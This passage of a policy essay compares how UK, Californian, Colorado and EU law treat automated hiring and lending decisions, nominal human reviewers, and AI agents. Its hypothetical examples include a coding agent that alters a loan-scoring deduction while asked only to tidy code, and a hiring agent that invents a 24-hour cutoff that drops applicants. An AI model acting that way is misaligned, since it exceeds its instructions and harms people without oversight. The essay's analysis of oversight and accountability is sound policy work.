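Suppose 400 people apply for a job. A system scores their work histories and ranks the applicants, and the top 40 get interviews. Before any letters go out, a recruiter spends two minutes on each file and changes 12 of the 400 rankings.

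| Wording | Applies from | Does it cover this system? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: "no meaningful human involvement" | 5 February 2026 | Depends on her review | What she reads, and whether she can and does correct mistakes |
| California: "substantially replace" | 1 January 2027 | Depends on her review | Whether she analyses more than the score and has authority to change it |
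| Colorado: "materially influence" | 1 January 2027, unless delayed | Almost certainly | Proof that she would have picked the same people without the ranking |
| EU: high-risk unless no material influence | 2 December 2027 | Yes | A redesign that stops the system profiling candidates |

Two minutes may be enough to read a one-page CV and notice that the system has misread a job title, but probably not to compare a complicated career with the job's requirements. If the recruiter spends that time on the CV and the applicant's answers, the employer has a good case that the system is outside the British and Californian rules. If she looks only at the score and the system's summary, the system falls under both, however long she spends.

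The 3% doesn't settle it either. Someone she moves from 310th to 290th place still gets a rejection. If only two of her 12 changes lift somebody into the top 40, two people gain an interview, two others lose theirs, and 396 get the result the system gave them. That could still be a good review if the system was right about nearly all of them. To check whether she catches errors, the employer could add 20 invented applicants with badly wrong rankings. If she corrects 15, she is clearly reviewing the rankings, while correcting only two would suggest that she is mostly confirming them. None of the four laws requires such a test.

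How carefully she reads matters much less in Colorado. She starts from the list the ranking supplies and keeps 97% of it, which is material influence in any ordinary sense of the words. The employer's best defence would be that she agreed with the ranking without being influenced by it. If she first chose her own 40 with the scores hidden, and 39 of them matched the system's list, the ranking may have changed almost nothing. But an employer willing to have her do that for every job would have little use for the ranking.

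Under EU law, scoring people's work histories to predict how well they will do a job is profiling, so the exemption doesn't apply, even if the recruiter spends an hour on each file.

### Adding a reviewer on paper

Now suppose nobody used to open the files, and the employer wants to avoid the rules with as little work as possible. It has someone click "confirm" on each of the 400 results, which takes about 33 minutes at five seconds a click.

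Under the ICO's draft, this is a token gesture and the decisions remain automated, but someone has to discover that. One British safeguard requires the employer to tell the applicant about the automated decision, but an employer that claims a person decided won't send that notice. The applicant may then never learn that she had grounds to complain, and only the employer has records of how long anyone looked.

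Official figures can also miss automated decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of the large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead, and infers that many systems keep some human involvement. That inference seems too generous, because the ICO's own study of recruitment found employers using the same description for systems that made the decisions in practice.

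The assessment also reports that 84% of organisations using AI say they check its outputs, 67% say they check them significantly, and only 2% report no oversight. These figures are self-reported, so the organisations that say they check outputs could include some where a reviewer clicks "confirm" every five seconds.

California's rules are harder to satisfy by just clicking through files, because the reviewer has to analyse other information as well as the score. The employer could give her an hour's training, write her authority into the job description and display the CV beside the score. It would also need to slow her down, since a log of five-second reviews would look bad in court. At $40 an hour, 33 minutes of clicking costs about $22, while spending two minutes on each file costs about $533. Many companies could still easily afford $533 a job, and keeping each file open for two minutes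 doesn't prove that the reviewer read it.

In Colorado, the employer would do better to play down the ranking than to add a reviewer. It could tell recruiters in writing that the ranking is only one input, but still show them the applicants in ranked order. The comparison suggested earlier for credit scores can also test whether this instruction works. If the 40th applicant usually gets an interview and the equally qualified 41st doesn't, the instruction has had little effect.

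Adding a nominal human reviewer does not exempt a candidate-ranking system from the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act, because the exemption depends on what the system does. An employer could still comply poorly by relying on such a reviewer. The Act requires employers to assign oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it, but it doesn't set a minimum time per case or a share of errors the reviewer must catch.

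Companies have a strong incentive to avoid the statutory definition of an automated decision. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) links the EU's version of Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

Colorado's test is the hardest of the three non-EU tests to evade, but it also covers more cases in which a person really does make the decision. For example, a system may materially influence a recruiter's choice even if she uses its recommended list and then searches thousands of other CVs herself. This broader coverage is acceptable if the duties are light, such as telling applicants about the system, but harder to justify if each use requires a long assessment.

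British central government departments must publish, in a register, details of algorithmic tools that have a "significant influence" on decisions with public effect. By November 2025 the register listed more than 100 systems, including tools for detecting welfare fraud and choosing tax investigations. A department can't leave a tool off the register just because an official signs the final letter, so this rule is a better model for disclosure than the test in Article 22A.

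### Agents fall between the definitions

The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that neither the British Act nor the EU AI Act expressly addresses AI agents. Both can apply to them, but most choices a coding or shopping agent makes fall outside all four definitions.

An agent that chooses how a website stores its passwords could expose thousands of customers if it chooses badly. But the choice isn't a decision about a person under the British or American rules, because the agent hasn't evaluated any of those customers or decided whether one of them gets a loan or a job. Writing ordinary website code isn't on the EU's high-risk list either.

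The case is different if the agent works on software that makes such decisions. Under the lender's points formula described earlier, an applicant with two missed payments and eight years in her job scores 700 − 120 + 40 = 620, just enough for the loan. If a coding agent asked to tidy up the program changes the deduction for each missed payment from 60 points to 65, her score falls to 610 and the lender refuses her.

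The refusal is an automated decision if no person is meaningfully involved, and the laws on lending would apply to it. The agent's edit probably isn't, because it changed a rule for everybody and wasn't about her. But the edit is why she didn't get the loan. If the lender has to explain the refusal, it needs a record of who or what changed the deduction, and when.

A shopping agent's choice between a $9 mouse pad and an $18 one falls far short of a consequential decision. MROCO, the manufacturer that loses thousands of sales after a model update, isn't protected either, because these laws protect people, not companies. A purchase could qualify if the user asked for health insurance and the agent chose a policy that excluded her medication. Even then, the laws would be an awkward fit, because they are mostly written for companies that make decisions about customers, and this agent chooses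 on the customer's behalf.

Inside Privacy reports the ICO's view that agents' work may include automated decisions, and that the extra duties arise when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. This test works less well when the effect builds up over many steps than when one step clearly settles someone's case.

Suppose an employer tells an AI agent to fill a job, and 1,000 suitable people are looking for work. The agent advertises on one website, which 400 of them use. Its wording puts off half of those, so 200 apply. To save time, it then drops everyone who doesn't answer a follow-up question within 24 hours. That leaves 120 of the original 1,000 before any person has looked at an application.

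British law would probably apply to the 80 people the agent dropped. The ICO exempts fixed rules because a human chose them, but the agent made up the 24-hour rule itself. The other 800 never applied, so the agent had no information about them and made no decision about any one of them. Colorado's definition may cover slightly more, because it includes decisions that relate to someone's "access to" employment. Still, a person who never saw the advert would find it hard to show that there was a decision about her.

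### Proposals for regulating a chain of actions

On 8 October 2026, the British regulator, the ICO, asked companies to submit evidence on AI agents by 20 November. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that the replies will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and that the regulator will take the code into account when it enforces the law. Four UK regulators had already agreed in March that existing rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection apply to agents.

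Rijo's *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026) counts 30 requests for evidence from the ICO. Among other things, the ICO asks how logs can support lawful decisions made in several stages, how companies can record an agent's identity beside each action, and whether a summary after the task can show what the agent did and whose data it used. These are the right questions for the hiring agent, because its effect is visible only when someone looks at all the steps together. So far the ICO has only asked questions, and it concedes that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges".

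The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends human decisions at points chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The hiring agent's choice of website removed 600 people, while the step where it dropped applicants removed only 80. Dropping applicants is an obvious point for a human decision, but choosing a website looks harmless and is easy to reverse, so a law that requires approval only for risky or irreversible steps could easily miss it. The employer would also have to check the whole process afterwards, for instance by comparing the people who applied with qualified people in the area.

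Another proposal is for people to set limits before the agent starts. The ICO's payment-card example helps show when such limits amount to a human decision. If a user writes "never spend more than $20", an agent that passes over a $25 mouse pad is applying her decision, but if she writes "buy a good one", the agent has to decide what is good. Advance rules therefore settle the cases they clearly exclude and leave the agent to choose among the rest.

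They also need people to make the rules in advance, and participants in Yan's experiment mostly had the agent ask them later instead. Requiring approval of every action isn't a good alternative, given how poorly Anthropic's paid testers did with approval prompts. But a law that accepted any written policy as oversight would be just as easy to satisfy on paper. It would make more sense to require the company to test whether its limits stop the actions they are meant to stop.

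### Recording the task, the review and the responsible company

An employer that uses the ranking system could write "AI supports our recruiters, who make all decisions". Applicants would learn much more from something like this:

*We asked the system to rank 400 applicants and propose 40 for interview. A recruiter with authority to change any ranking opened every file, for about two minutes each. She made 12 changes, which altered the result for four people. Our company is responsible for every outcome.*

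This statement covers what the employer delegated, what review took place and who is responsible for the result. It doesn't use the words "tool" or "decision-maker", and a regulator can check each part against the log. The hiring agent would need a longer statement that includes the website it chose and the 24-hour rule. A receipt for a mouse pad could add that the agent compared eight listings on one site, that nobody reviewed its choice, and which company will refund the buyer if the agent went over her limit.

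Responsibility is the easiest part to put into law, because nobody has to establish who decided. According to the ICO, an organisation remains responsible for personal data when it hands work to an agent. "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance," Richard Nevinson said in Stan's *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026). Where several companies supply parts of an agent, the statement should name the one a person can complain to, and the companies can divide the cost among themselves.

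Keeping these records has drawbacks. They contain applicants' personal data, which the employer has to protect, and they track how long recruiters spend on each file, which few recruiters will like. Publishing the average time would also encourage managers to raise it, and recruiters can leave a file open without reading it. The share of planted errors that a reviewer catches is harder to fake. Reviewing 20 invented applications at two minutes each would take a recruiter 40 minutes, and somebody would also have to write them. A large employer could do this every few months, but it would be excessive for a company that hires twice a year.

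Records also won't stop a firm from adding a nominal reviewer if her signature still removes the applicant's rights. A law could remove that incentive by entitling people to an explanation and a human review whenever a system has ranked or scored them for a consequential decision, even if a person made the final choice. If 5% of the 360 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, the 18 reviews would take four and a half hours per job, about a third of the time the recruiter now spends opening every file. The insurance cases suggest that many people with good grounds wouldn't ask for a review, so the employer would still need to check a sample of the applicants who didn't.
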